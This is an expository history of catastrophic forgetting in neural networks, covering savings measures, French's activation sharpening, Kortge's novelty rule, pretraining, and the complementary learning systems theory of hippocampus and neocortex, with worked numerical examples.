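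Teachers add these reminders to consolidate earlier learning. Hetherington and Seidenberg's simulations suggested to them that consolidation specifically limits the interference that new learning causes. On this view, the network's need for reminders supports it as a model of children, who apparently need them too.

The argument is reasonable, but it rests on how textbooks are laid out. Hetherington and Seidenberg did not count how often old sums come back or take the proportions in their schedule from any textbook. Their schedule still grouped the sums by the number being added, although they had said that teachers don't do this. They called the realism of a schedule "simply an empirical question", and suggested only that learning arithmetic is more concurrent than McCloskey and Cohen had recognised.

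They agreed that interference under strict blocking is massive. But they described their own simulations, including the 91 per cent result, and McCloskey and Cohen's as individual points in a very large space of possible networks, learning procedures and training schedules, which could not establish a limit of the whole approach. For that, they wanted either mathematical analysis, like Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 study of what simple networks can compute, or realistic models that reproduce detailed data on human behaviour. They wrote that research on symbolic AI had already shown that studying toy problems does not reveal general principles.

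### Memory for items or leftover structure

A network can relearn old material quickly without having kept anything specific to it, so the savings test can't show whether the network kept any of that material. Hinton and Plaut had already found that retraining on some old associations partly restores the others. Harvey and Stone (1995), in *Unicycling Helps Your French*, showed that training on unrelated material can also restore old associations. They trained a network of the same size on 100 random associations, then damaged that knowledge by training the network on 5 new ones. Next, they trained it on another 5, unrelated to either set. In 63 per cent of 380 runs, the first epoch of this unrelated training improved performance on the original 100.

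They explain this geometrically, treating the network's weights as the coordinates of a single point in a space with about 2,000 dimensions. Damage moves this point from the old solution to somewhere on a sphere around that solution. Training on unrelated material then moves the point towards some distant third point. Almost every straight path to a distant point cuts through the inside of the sphere if the directions are random and the space has so many dimensions. The weights therefore move closer to the old solution before they move away from it.

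The effect was weaker in practice than in theory because training does not move the weights in random directions. After the fifth epoch, fewer than half of the runs still performed better than before. The effect is too brief to explain Hetherington and Seidenberg's savings over 25 epochs, but it shows why a recovery does not prove that the network has stored something about each item. Training on the threes could have contributed to the recovery of the ones.

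*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) used the kind of control that the 1989 test lacked. Zhou taught a language model with 1.5 billion weights invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. In the training data for a control version, "Myrorak" and "zoridium" appeared equally often, but never together. A third version learned a wrong answer to the same question. All three then trained on a stream of other new facts, with no reminders, and Zhou measured how fast each learned the right answer.

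The model that had once learned the fact relearned it faster than the control, saving about 0.7 of a training step, or about 18 per cent of the roughly four steps that a completely new fact required. The model that had learned a wrong answer had no detectable advantage over the control, so practice with the question probably does not explain the result, although the wrong answer may have interfered with learning the right one. Some of what a network keeps is therefore specific to the fact. However, the first model had only partly forgotten the fact, and still favoured the right answer more than the control did before relearning began. It still relearned faster when Zhou adjusted for this.

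Leftover structure can also produce savings, or faster relearning, after an apparently complete loss. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another, to imitate the experience of children adopted abroad. In models that went from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9 per cent. With scrambled sound input it was 25.4 per cent, so the models were getting almost nothing from the German speech. Yet models with an early first language relearned it 14 per cent faster than models without one learned it. The traces were mainly in the lowest layers, which process features of sound more basic than the individual speech sounds of a language. Replacing those layers with ones from a model that had never heard the first language removed at least a significant part of the advantage.

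The models retained a way of processing sound rather than a stock of words. This was still partly specific to the lost language, because they had an advantage even over models that had started with a related language. So there is no sharp line between memory for the material and general structure. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) draws a related distinction for language models. A model can lose access to all its old facts at once, in a way that depends on features shared across the new examples, and it can also lose individual facts more gradually.

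The fast recovery in 1989 looks like the reversal of a shared loss of access, because the ones returned almost all together. But the threes also improved, even though the network had no earlier learning of them to recover.

### How deep the forgetting goes

Ratcliff's recognition task was a harder case for the reply, because Hetherington and Seidenberg had granted that its strict sequence was realistic. Tetewsky, Shultz and Buckingham (1993), in *Reducing retroactive interference in connectionist models of recognition memory*, applied the savings measure to an expanded version of the task, counting how many epochs a network needed to relearn a set of patterns. By this measure, ordinary backpropagation retained at least 80 per cent of what it had learned. They also tried cascade-correlation, a learning method that adds hidden units as the task requires them. One version of cascade-correlation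 retained as much as 90 per cent, and another more than 95 per cent.

These figures make it hard to say that training on new patterns erased the old ones, but they don't make backpropagation an adequate model of recognition. A person in a recognition experiment has to judge an item when it appears, without studying it again, and a network that needs more training before it responds correctly can't do that. A network that has drifted towards copying its inputs may also learn any pattern quickly, old or new. Savings of 80 per cent are therefore evidence of memory for the old patterns only if they exceed the savings the same network shows on patterns it has never seen.

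Savings are not always large, either. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a review of the first decade of research, French (1999) credits Hetherington and Seidenberg with introducing savings as a measure, and adds that later work found cases in which forgetting is not "shallow" in their sense.

The clearest case in the review comes from an experiment with rats. The rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds after it, and then 40 seconds again. They took as long to return to 40 seconds as they had taken to change to 8. French took this as a sign that learning the new interval had erased the old one. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly. French thought a standard backpropagation network would behave in almost exactly the same way. However, the first result compares learning 8 seconds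 with relearning 40, so it would be stronger evidence of forgetting if the two intervals were known to be equally hard to learn.

How deeply a network forgets depends on how it learns. In *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*, French and Chater (2002) trained a small network to identify the party of 20 members of the US Congress from their votes, one member at a time, without returning to earlier ones. Afterwards, ordinary backpropagation needed an average of 30.8 epochs to relearn a member, while a method they had designed to protect old learning needed 16.9. The average error before relearning differed by only 0.05, so judged by error alone, the two networks would have seemed to forget almost equally.

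Each measure can therefore miss something the other detects. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, compared four ways of measuring forgetting in modern networks and found that switching between reasonable measures could dramatically change a study's conclusions. For networks that learn a series of tasks from labelled examples, they recommend measuring both what the network retains and how fast it relearns. Hetherington and Seidenberg's argument for a second measure has held up better than their evidence that the network had retained the ones addition facts.

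### Whether reminders answer the claim or grant it

McCloskey and Cohen had said that the networks fail when they are not trained again on old material. Hetherington and Seidenberg prevented most of this failure by retraining the networks on the old material. French writes that learning with rehearsal "is not truly sequential". He grants that people do meet many old items again, but they don't have to in order to remember them.

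Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on what the network is supposed to model. It works for arithmetic, because children do practise old sums, and a model of how they learn should include that practice. But anyone who makes the same reply about memory in general concedes the main point. Someone who reads a novel and then spends a month on other books will still remember much of the plot, and an overlapping training schedule does not explain how.

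Murre tested how far the reply applies beyond arithmetic, using his encoder and its ten random patterns, which follow no rule that the network could learn. When the network had learned the patterns strictly one after another, its recall had ended up worse than before training. Training it on two blocks of five had reduced the loss of recall but not eliminated it.

He then imitated the overlapping stages with a moving window. With a window of three, the network trained on A, then on A and B, then on A, B and C, then on B, C and D, and so on. Wider windows helped more, but even the widest, a window of four, did hardly better than the two blocks. Murre concluded that Hetherington and Seidenberg's findings about strict blocking do not carry over directly to other models.

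The material probably explains the difference. In the addition task, the sums still in training followed the same rule as the sums that had dropped out, so practising 3 + 5 could help preserve 1 + 5. With random patterns, training on H, I and J does nothing to protect A. If this explanation is right, the regularity of addition did much to preserve the ones sums in stage 5.

Murre had more success when he chose the reminders at random from everything the network had already learned. With three or four old patterns accompanying each new one, the interference fell sharply, and he judged that the method could virtually eliminate it. The total amount of rehearsal was no greater than with the moving window, but older patterns got more of it. With three old patterns per round, the first pattern takes part in about seven of the ten rounds on average, whereas a window of three drops it after the third.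 Reminders mostly fail to protect the oldest material unless they include some of it.

Later work on larger networks supports Hetherington and Seidenberg on one point, that training in two strict blocks is an unusually harsh test. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) describes a network that learned ten tasks, returning to old ones as new ones were introduced. Learning the second task interfered strongly with the first, and an experiment with only two tasks would have stopped there. But the interference shrank each time the network returned to the first task, and it had almost disappeared by the last few rounds.

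But retraining on a few old examples may preserve the trace of earlier learning without keeping the network's answers correct. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) compares a network's own answers with those of a simple classifier trained on its internal activity. Replaying a small part of the old data was enough to keep the internal activity informative about the old tasks. Keeping the network's own answers correct took far more, and the network matched the classifier only when nearly all the old data was replayed. Hetherington and Seidenberg had reasoned that because relearning is fast, "some minimal retraining" would be enough. Fast relearning is evidence that a trace remains, but it doesn't show how much retraining a network needs to keep answering correctly.

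The reminders also have to come from somewhere. In a classroom, the teacher supplies them. Murre suggested that people learning a list supply their own by silently repeating earlier items, a process psychologists call the articulatory loop. He acknowledged that his simulation covered only part of this, because it assumed that every old pattern was still fully available. The program kept perfect copies outside the network and fed them back in, whereas a person can rehearse only what they still remember.

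## The search for a cause, 1989 to 1995: overlapping representations and prior knowledge

Changing the training schedule does not change the network itself. From about 1990, several researchers accepted that strict blocking causes severe interference in standard networks, and asked what in the network produces it. If they could find the cause, they might be able to remove it without giving up backpropagation or distributed representations. Some blamed the way the hidden layer represents items, and others blamed the rule that changes the weights. A few thought the interference occurred because the networks of 1989 had started with no prior knowledge.

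### French's claim about overlap

In *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, French (1991) argued that forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap between distributed representations. A fully distributed network generalises but also forgets, whereas a look-up table, with a separate entry for every item, does neither. French proposed a compromise called a semi-distributed representation, in which each item would strongly activate a few hidden units, so that two items would rarely depend on the same ones.

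The claim extends the rule from the three-weight example to the connections between the hidden and output units. The output units receive their input from the hidden layer, so the hidden activations take the place of the input patterns **a** and **b**. If two items activate entirely different hidden units, training on one cannot change the output for the other through those connections.

French measured overlap by taking the smaller of the two activations at each hidden unit and averaging over the layer. To reduce it, he added half a step to ordinary backpropagation. The network first computes its hidden activations for an item. The procedure picks out the k most active units and moves them a little towards 1, while moving the rest a little towards 0:

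A(new) = A(old) + α(1 − A(old)) for the k most active units

A(new) = A(old) − αA(old) for the others

French called the procedure activation sharpening and set α, the sharpening factor, to 0.2. The procedure treats the difference between the old and new activations as an error and adjusts the weights between the input and hidden layers to reduce it. A normal forward and backward pass follows, and then the cycle repeats.

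Take two items and four hidden units, with k = 1:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1, before | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Item 1, sharpened | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Item 2, before | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Item 2, sharpened | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.32 |

The overlap is 0.45 before sharpening and 0.36 after. If the weights followed these targets exactly, ten rounds would reduce the overlap to about 0.05. In practice the weights move only part of the way, and the ordinary learning that follows may push them back. The reduction also depends on the two items having different most active units. If unit 1 had been most active for both, sharpening would have increased their overlap at that unit.

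Sharpening also protects the weights leading into the hidden layer. With an S-shaped activation function, the change to a unit's incoming weights includes the factor A(1 − A), which is 0.25 when the unit's activation A is 0.5 and about 0.05 when A is 0.05. New learning therefore changes the incoming weights of nearly inactive units very little. French also pointed out that sharpening continues after the network has learned an item, so extra practice makes the item harder to unlearn. In a standard network, he said, 1,000 cycles of training protect an association no better than 100.

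### The test of sharpening

French trained a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units on eleven associations. He then taught it one more and counted how many cycles it needed to relearn one of the original eleven. He stopped any run that reached 500 cycles. The table gives French's averages over twenty runs and the number of active hidden units that two items would share by chance if sharpening left exactly k of the eight on.

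| Units sharpened (k) | Cycles to relearn | Units shared by chance (k²/8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard backpropagation) | 330 | – |
| 1 | 81 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 58 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 175 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 326 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 346 | 3.1 |

A later copy of the paper lists 53 cycles for two units. With either figure, the best setting cut relearning time by more than 80%, and the benefit was gone by the time half the layer was active.

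Chance overlap would favour one unit over two, yet two did slightly better. This may be noise, but it could also be because eleven items can't each have their own unit in a layer of eight. With k = 1, some items have to share the only unit that represents them. There are 28 ways to choose two units from eight, enough to give every item a different pair. French suggested using the smallest k that provides enough distinct combinations, which here is two.

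These results measure relearning, not how accurate the network's answers were before retraining. When French first presented the old association again, the network did very badly, with an average error above 0.5 and a maximum almost always above 0.95. He described this failure in general terms and did not exempt the sharpened networks. He gave no figure for how quickly a sharpened network learns an association it has never seen, so part of the gain could come from faster learning in general. Hetherington and Seidenberg's savings test had the same ambiguity.

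French reported that sharpening was also ineffective for large sets of items, because local representations leave the network with fewer possible hidden patterns. His paper, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, summarizes a 1993 workshop and has the same main title as McCloskey and Cohen's chapter. Only four of the 28 pairs can coexist without sharing a unit, and even a hidden layer of 50 units has room for only 25 such pairs. Murre found that in many situations a sharpened network is quite likely never to learn even its first list, because items within the list collide.

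French had already abandoned an earlier method for a similar reason. He and Terry Jones had varied the learning rate from one connection to another, much as Sutton had suggested in 1986. This worked in very small networks but not in larger ones. At the workshop he presented prototype biasing as a replacement for sharpening. A separate network learns a prototype for each target pattern, and the main network makes the hidden representation of a new item resemble the prototype for its target. It also pushes that representation away from the preceding item's, more strongly when their targets differ more. The resulting representations were well separated but still used many units, and French reported a significant decrease in forgetting.

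He also refined his account of the cause, saying that forgetting was worst when high overlap coincided with a large error on the new item. In the three-weight example, the damage is likewise the product of overlap and error, so overlap does no harm when the network already gets the new item right.

### Kortge and the learning rule

Chris Kortge, then at Stanford, thought the fault lay in backpropagation, not in the network itself. In *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks* (1990), he started from the fact that gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces error fastest, but about half of all possible directions also reduce it, more slowly. This leaves some freedom to choose a direction that interferes less with old items.

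Ordinary backpropagation changes a weight in proportion to the activation of the unit that feeds it, whether or not that unit's activity has anything to do with the error. Kortge wanted to change mainly the weights from the unfamiliar parts of a pattern. His network was an encoder, which learns to reproduce its input, so he could define novelty as the input minus the output, the part of the pattern that the network did not yet reproduce.

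A linear encoder with four units and no hidden layer shows why this works. Suppose its weights start at zero and it learns the old item perfectly before it is trained on the new one.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old item | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New item | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output for the new item | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Novelty (input − output) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

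The network responds to the new item with a half-strength copy of the old one. If gradient descent trains it on the new item until the error is gone, its output for the old item becomes (0.625, 0.625, 0.625, 0.125), and the fourth unit is badly wrong. Under Kortge's rule, the novelty values replace the input activations in the calculation of each weight change. The unit-by-unit products of the novelty and the old item sum to 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.125 − 0.375 = 0. The novelty is therefore orthogonal to the old item, so learning the new item leaves the output for the old one unchanged. Learning is slower, however, because at the same learning rate the first step removes only three-quarters as much error as it does under gradient descent.

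With a hidden layer, the result is only approximate. Kortge obtained a novelty value for each hidden unit by feeding the input novelty through the first layer of weights as if it were another pattern. He admitted that the justification for this was "not strong", and that his definitions of novelty were heuristics. In the rare cases where the hidden novelty didn't correlate with the actual hidden activity, he left the second layer of weights unchanged.

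His main test used 32 input units, 16 hidden units and 32 output units. The network learned 15 random patterns one at a time and never returned to any of them. Afterwards it reproduced the early patterns better under the novelty rule than under backpropagation. But backpropagation also forgot much less than it had in Ratcliff's experiments. Kortge attributed this partly to his units, which ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 instead of 0 to 1, and partly to larger starting weights. David Rumelhart had suggested that larger weights would protect old items by pushing units towards the flat ends of their S-shaped activation curve. Larger networks also helped both methods, so the novelty rule may not have been necessary for unrelated patterns.

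The difference was much greater for similar patterns. Kortge made each item from the same prototype by flipping each element with a probability of 0.25, so any two items agreed on 62.5 per cent of their elements on average, compared with 50 per cent for random patterns. A network trained on these items with backpropagation forgot heavily, and making it four times as large did not help. The novelty rule still produced very little interference. This is probably the more realistic test, because successive experiences tend to resemble each other.

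Kortge also tested Ratcliff's other complaint, that further training did not reliably make networks better at telling studied items from new ones. He varied the practice on each item from 1 to 512 steps. Discrimination rose with practice under the novelty rule, apart from one insignificant dip. It also mostly rose under backpropagation when the starting weights were large, but small starting weights produced irregular curves much like Ratcliff's. Kortge concluded that Ratcliff had found a problem with certain settings, not with all encoders.

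In another simulation, Kortge trained a network on two lists that contained the same items different numbers of times, then tested its estimates of how often each item had appeared in one of the lists. He used 80 of the 120 input units to represent the list context. On an index where 0 means no influence from the other list and 1 means no discrimination between the lists, the network scored 0.093, against 0.097 for people in a comparable experiment. Backpropagation could also perform this task, except when similar items caused heavy interference.

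The novelty rule's main restriction is that it needs an encoder, because subtracting the output from the input makes sense only when both describe the same thing on matching units. In McCloskey and Cohen's networks, the input and output were different things, such as a sum and its answer, or "dax" and "regal", so the subtraction would be meaningless. Early runs also suggested that the rule stored less than backpropagation in small networks trained heavily on each pattern.

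### Changing what the network receives

Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist then at the University of Oklahoma, reduced the overlap between input patterns before they reached the hidden layer by coding input units as −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1. The patterns (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) share one of their two active units, so half of any correction to a linear unit's output for one pattern carries over to its output for the other. Recoded as (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), the patterns are orthogonal, and nothing carries over. According to French's workshop summary, the technique significantly reduced interference in backpropagation networks.

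How much symmetric coding can help depends on the input patterns. For random patterns with half their units on, it reduces the average carry-over in a linear unit from a half to zero. It makes no difference for McCloskey and Cohen's addition inputs, which had only a quarter of their units on (seven of 28). For example, the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 agree on 26 units and disagree on two, so the carry-over is (26 − 2)/28, or six-sevenths, the same as without symmetric coding.

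John Kruschke's ALCOVE, a model of how people learn categories, limits overlap through the design of its hidden units. Each one has a fixed position in the space of possible inputs, and its activation falls off exponentially as the input gets further from that position. If the activation halved with each step of distance, a hidden unit three steps away would be at one-eighth of its maximum. An input therefore activates only the hidden units near it, and learning about a distant input changes those units' weights very little. French considered ALCOVE free of catastrophic forgetting, but noted that interference grows again when each hidden unit responds to a wider range of inputs. Inputs that are close together can still interfere with each other, and "dax" in list 1 would be close to "dax" in list 2 unless the model gave a lot of weight to the context.

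French saw the same principle in Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, which was not a backpropagation network. It typically has a million storage locations and writes each pattern to about a thousand of them, so two unrelated patterns share about one location. Unlike standard networks, which fail long before they are full, it works well until it holds somewhat fewer than 100,000 patterns. After that, old patterns degrade and it can't store new ones properly either.

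Reducing overlap harmed generalisation in some models but not in others. Kortge called interference and generalisation two sides of the same coin, since in both cases learning one pattern changes the output for another. French had written in 1991 that "you can't have it both ways" and expected his own method, sharpening, to lose information. Lewandowsky tested this trade-off and found that it was only partly true. According to French's summary of the workshop, sharpening and similar methods reduced interference without harming generalisation, because they made the final weights more robust but did not alter how the hidden units respond across the range of inputs. Generalisation did suffer in models built like ALCOVE, with fixed hidden units whose response regions were too narrow to overlap. A new input in such a model may fall where few trained units are active, so the network can apply little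 of what it has learned.

### A common factor

Murre reviewed these remedies in 1992 and concluded that all the successful ones either make the hidden representations of successively learned material more distinct or bypass the hidden layer. Sharpening explicitly makes the representations more distinct. Kortge's rule emphasises what distinguishes a new pattern from old ones, ALCOVE's units each respond to only part of the input space, and symmetric coding helps orthogonal inputs stay orthogonal in the hidden layer. Murre also included the reminders used in Hetherington and Seidenberg's overlapping schedule and in his own simulations of random rehearsal, which keep old items in training while the network forms representations of new ones.

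He based this partly on an analysis of Ratcliff's first simulations, where he traced nearly all the interference to overlap in the hidden layer. Backpropagation had separated the representations of items within a list well enough, but representations from one list and the next were related almost at random. We would expect this from the way the network learns. When two items are trained together, errors on both push their representations apart, but once the first has left training, nothing pushes the second away from it.

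Murre calculated that an overlap of as few as two active units can make a network almost completely unlearn an old pattern. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a standard network, which activates about half its hidden units for any item. If each item activates a random four units out of eight, two items share at least two of them 76 per cent of the time. With ten active units out of 20, this rises to above 99.9 per cent. A larger hidden layer therefore makes damaging overlap more likely when half the units are active. In French's table, the average overlap is also two units at k = 4, where the advantage of sharpening disappears.

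For most of the remedies, however, Murre inferred the common factor from how they work and did not measure the overlap. Kortge's rule fits this pattern least well. The four-unit example has no hidden layer, and its two inputs overlap exactly as much under Kortge's rule as before, yet the interference vanishes. Overlap does damage only when combined with a rule that changes weights in proportion to activity. French was right that overlap is the cause in networks trained by ordinary backpropagation, the ones in dispute, but a different learning rule can avoid much of the harm without removing the overlap.

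### Networks that already know something

Sharpening, the novelty rule and ALCOVE all alter the network. Olivier Brousse and Paul Smolensky, at the University of Colorado, kept standard backpropagation and changed the material the network had to learn. People learn new words and facts with little interference. *Virtual memories and Massive Generalization in Connectionist Combinatorial Learning* (1989) proposed that this is because such material is combinatorial, meaning that larger items are built from smaller parts and a learner who can handle the parts can handle new combinations.

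Their networks were encoders with fewer hidden units than inputs, and each letter in each position had its own random binary code. In an early experiment, they trained one on 100 four-letter English words. It then got fewer than five output bits wrong on 87 per cent of 1,000 unseen English words, 45 per cent of random letter strings, and 22 per cent of random bit patterns. It also learned the unseen words faster than the strings or bit patterns.

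The main experiments used strings made from 26 letters. Brousse and Smolensky trained a network on 50 strings, then on one new string alone for up to five trials. If the network learned the new string and still got all 50 originals right, they called the new string a virtual memory. They estimated that a network trained on six-letter strings had about 2.8 million virtual memories, and could reproduce about 10,000 other strings correctly without further training.

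Both numbers are small compared with the almost 309 million possible six-letter strings. The virtual memories are about 0.9 per cent of these, so in a random sample of 10,000 strings, the network could learn only about 90 within five trials without damaging what it knew. Brousse and Smolensky described their figure as a lower bound, since more trials or smaller steps might have increased it.

They also tested whether the trained network could absorb each new string on its own. That does not show that a network could absorb a hundred of them in a row, and McCloskey and Cohen, like Ratcliff, had studied learning in sequence. The standard of correctness was also fairly lenient: each output only had to be within 0.4 of its target, so the outputs for the 50 originals could have drifted somewhat without counting as disturbed.

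Structure did matter, though. With four-letter strings, random bit patterns were only between a seventh and a twelfth as likely as letter strings to be virtual memories, so Brousse and Smolensky limited their claim to combinatorial domains. The adjective paired with "dax", by contrast, is arbitrary, and nothing a network has learned about other syllables could help it work out the answer.

Hetherington proposed prior knowledge as a remedy in its own right. At the 1993 workshop, he described first training a network on many items of the same type as those it would later learn in sequence. French wrote in his summary that interference "may be virtually eliminated" by this method. Ken McRae and Hetherington likewise reported in a paper that year that interference disappeared in networks pretrained on a sample of the domain. Hetherington explained the effect in terms of overlap. A network that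 starts from random weights has learned nothing that would make it represent two new items differently. A pretrained network has already learned which differences matter in that kind of material, so its representations of new items overlap less from the start, without any special rule to separate them.

This is an attractive reply to McCloskey and Cohen, whose network started with no experience of words, while the volunteers in Barnes and Underwood's experiment had many years of it. Kortge had made a similar point when he defended his large starting weights as a crude stand-in for the knowledge people bring to an experiment, though he conceded that random weights might not capture it. The idea later gained support from *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer, 2022), which found that large pretrained networks were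 significantly more resistant to forgetting than networks trained from random weights.

The 1993 result has two weaknesses as evidence about memory. First, Hetherington measured forgetting by savings, but a network pretrained on similar material should learn any item of that type quickly, even one it has never seen. Second, the prior knowledge has to come from somewhere. If the network acquires it through concurrent training, the method assumes a condition that McCloskey and Cohen said people don't have. Pretraining could explain why an adult learns a new fact without losing old ones, but it doesn't explain how the adult acquired that prior knowledge.

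Arbitrary pairings also remain difficult. Pretraining on syllables might teach a network to represent "dax" and "teg" very differently, which would reduce interference within a list. But it wouldn't necessarily teach the network to represent "dax in list 1" differently from "dax in list 2", which it must do to remember both lists.

### Remembering too much

In 1995 Noel and Amanda Sharkey described the opposite problem to the forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen had reported. A network that has learned enough of a domain may stop forgetting because it has learned a general rule that covers all of it, but it then responds to every new input as if it had seen it before. For an encoder that rule is to copy the input, which may be why Ratcliff's networks were poor at distinguishing old items from new ones.

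Brousse and Smolensky had checked that their networks were not simply copying their input. With four-letter strings, the networks reproduced between 23 and 52 times as many new letter strings as random bit patterns. But this shows only that they could distinguish letter strings from noise. In Ratcliff's recognition task, the network has to distinguish a string it has studied from an equally well-formed string that it hasn't. The networks reproduced 10,000 unseen strings as accurately as the 50 studied ones, so in this task they would falsely recognise all 10,000. Generalisation on this scale is useful in arithmetic, where an unpractised sum still has a right answer, but it makes a network very bad at recognition.

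McLaren went to the other extreme and gave each arbitrary pair its own hidden unit. In his modified form of backpropagation, the hidden units compete for each pair, and only the winner gets a high learning rate for its connections to the output. Suppose one unit has learned to produce "regal" for "dax" in list 1. In list 2, "regal" is the wrong response to "dax", and ordinary backpropagation would weaken that unit's connections. McLaren's procedure instead excludes the unit from the competition and lowers its bias until it stays inactive. This preserves its connections, and the unit becomes active again when "dax" and the list 1 context appear together.

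The network learned list 1 and then list 2, each with eight pairs. Afterwards, every output for both lists was within 0.1 of its target. On a stricter schedule, with two pairs in each list, training never returned to a pair after moving on, and the network's outputs were weak but still correct by best match. So interference can be avoided even for arbitrary pairs with contradictory answers, a case that neither combinatorial structure nor pretraining had dealt with.

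The eight-pair network also remembered far more than Barnes and Underwood's volunteers, who could recall only about half of the first list. McCloskey and Cohen had asked for a model that forgets gradually, and a network with no interference forgets too little to match the human result. Giving each pair its own unit also doesn't help the network extract what the pairs have in common. McLaren restricted that arrangement to arbitrary material, treated material with statistical structure as a separate case, and thought the work might help explain the distinction between memory for particular episodes and general knowledge.

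## Rehearsal and two memory systems, 1995 to 1999

Overlapping representations let a network learn what its memories have in common but leave those memories open to interference, while separate hidden units protect the memories but miss the shared structure. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, argued that the brain avoids this trade-off by having both kinds of learner. In their theory, the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, changes its connections a little with each experience and gradually picks up the structure that many experiences share. The hippocampus, a much smaller structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores a single event quickly, using so few active neurons that even similar events share few of them. It later reactivates the event in the neocortex many times, changing the connections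 there slightly each time, until the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus.

McClelland helped found the PDP approach, but he and his colleagues accepted McCloskey and Cohen's result. They knew of attempts to eliminate the interference, but thought it more useful as an explanation of why animals need two memory systems. If a system that learns general structure through shared connections loses old knowledge whenever it learns something new quickly, an animal that needs both general knowledge and quick learning needs a second system. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) credit part of this idea to David Marr, who published a theory of the hippocampus in 1971.

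### The evidence from amnesia

Much of the case came from people and animals with damage to the hippocampus. The best-known patient was HM, whom William Scoville and Brenda Milner described in 1957. An operation had removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain. He remembered very little of what had happened since the operation or in the weeks and months before it. His intellect was intact, and his older memories apparently were too.

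People with this kind of damage can still acquire a skill over several sessions, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror. They can also judge as well as anyone else whether new items share the pattern of a list they have studied. But they are severely impaired at learning arbitrary pairs of words, the kind of task on which McCloskey and Cohen's network had forgotten its first list. This is roughly what we would expect if the damage had removed a fast learning system and left a slow one.

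The timing of the memory loss is stronger evidence because it bears on whether memories move from one system to the other. The brain might instead make two copies of each memory at the outset, a short-lived one in the hippocampus and a durable one in the neocortex, and never transfer anything between them. Removing the hippocampus would then leave only the neocortical copy, which could only fade, so an animal would remember no more if the operation came long after the learning than if it came the next day.

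In three studies, animals remembered more when the hippocampus was damaged longer after learning. Kim and Fanselow gave rats 15 pairings of a tone with a shock, then damaged the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later. Rats operated on after one day showed hardly any fear of the place where they had received the shocks, and the fear increased with the delay. Zola-Morgan and Squire trained monkeys to choose the rewarded object in each of 100 pairs. After surgery, the monkeys' accuracy was in the low 60s for pairs learned about a week beforehand, but about 70 per cent for pairs learned 11 weeks beforehand. Guessing would give 50 per cent. In some severe human cases, the advantage of older memories over newer ones extends over 15 years or more.

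Wilson and McNaughton also found evidence of replay. They recorded from 50 to 100 neurons at a time in the rat hippocampus and found that cells that had fired together while the rat explored tended to fire together again when it later rested or slept somewhere else. They had not done so during sleep before the exploration. The theory depends most on the hippocampus re-creating these patterns in the neocortex, but McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that there was little direct evidence of this.

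### Teaching a network about penguins

To show why the neocortex would need such help, McClelland and colleagues used a network that Rumelhart had designed to learn facts about living things. Its input is a name and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and its output is every correct completion, in this case grow, move and fly. Each name has its own input unit, so the input doesn't indicate that a robin is more like a canary than like an oak. After 500 epochs of interleaved training, the hidden representations had formed groups for trees, flowers, birds and fish, with the birds closer to the fish than to any plant. Because of this structure, when the researchers added to the training set the single fact that sparrows are birds, the network also gave sparrows the properties that robins and canaries share.

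McClelland and colleagues then taught the trained network about the penguin, a bird that can swim but can't fly. In what they called focused learning, they presented the penguin fact repeatedly on its own. In interleaved learning, they added it to the full set of facts and continued training on the whole set. The learning rate was the same in both.

The network learned about penguins much faster under focused training, but it also came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and do not fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because fish can do everything that a penguin can, while its answers about birds became much worse. The damage was not quite as bad as in McCloskey and Cohen's simulations. Interleaved training caused hardly any damage, and the network still learned the penguin fact in the end.

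The comparison counts only presentations of the penguin fact. Under interleaved training, the network also practised the rest of its knowledge between those presentations, so its total training far exceeded that count. An animal that could learn only this way could not remember anything that happened to it just once. In the theory, the hippocampus holds the new fact while this interleaved training takes place.

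McClelland and colleagues gave two reasons why a system that extracts structure has to learn slowly. One is statistical. Take a weight w that estimates how strongly the activities a and b of two units go together, and that changes after every experience by

Δw = ε(ab − w)

If the learning rate ε is 1, the weight reflects only the latest experience. If ε is 0.1, the latest experience contributes 10 per cent of the estimate, the one before it 9 per cent, and so on, which makes the estimate about as reliable as a plain average of 19 experiences. If ε is 0.01, the estimate is about as reliable as an average of 199. The other reason for a low learning rate is that gradient descent calculates the best change to each weight as if all the other weights stayed the same, which is nearly true only when every change is small.

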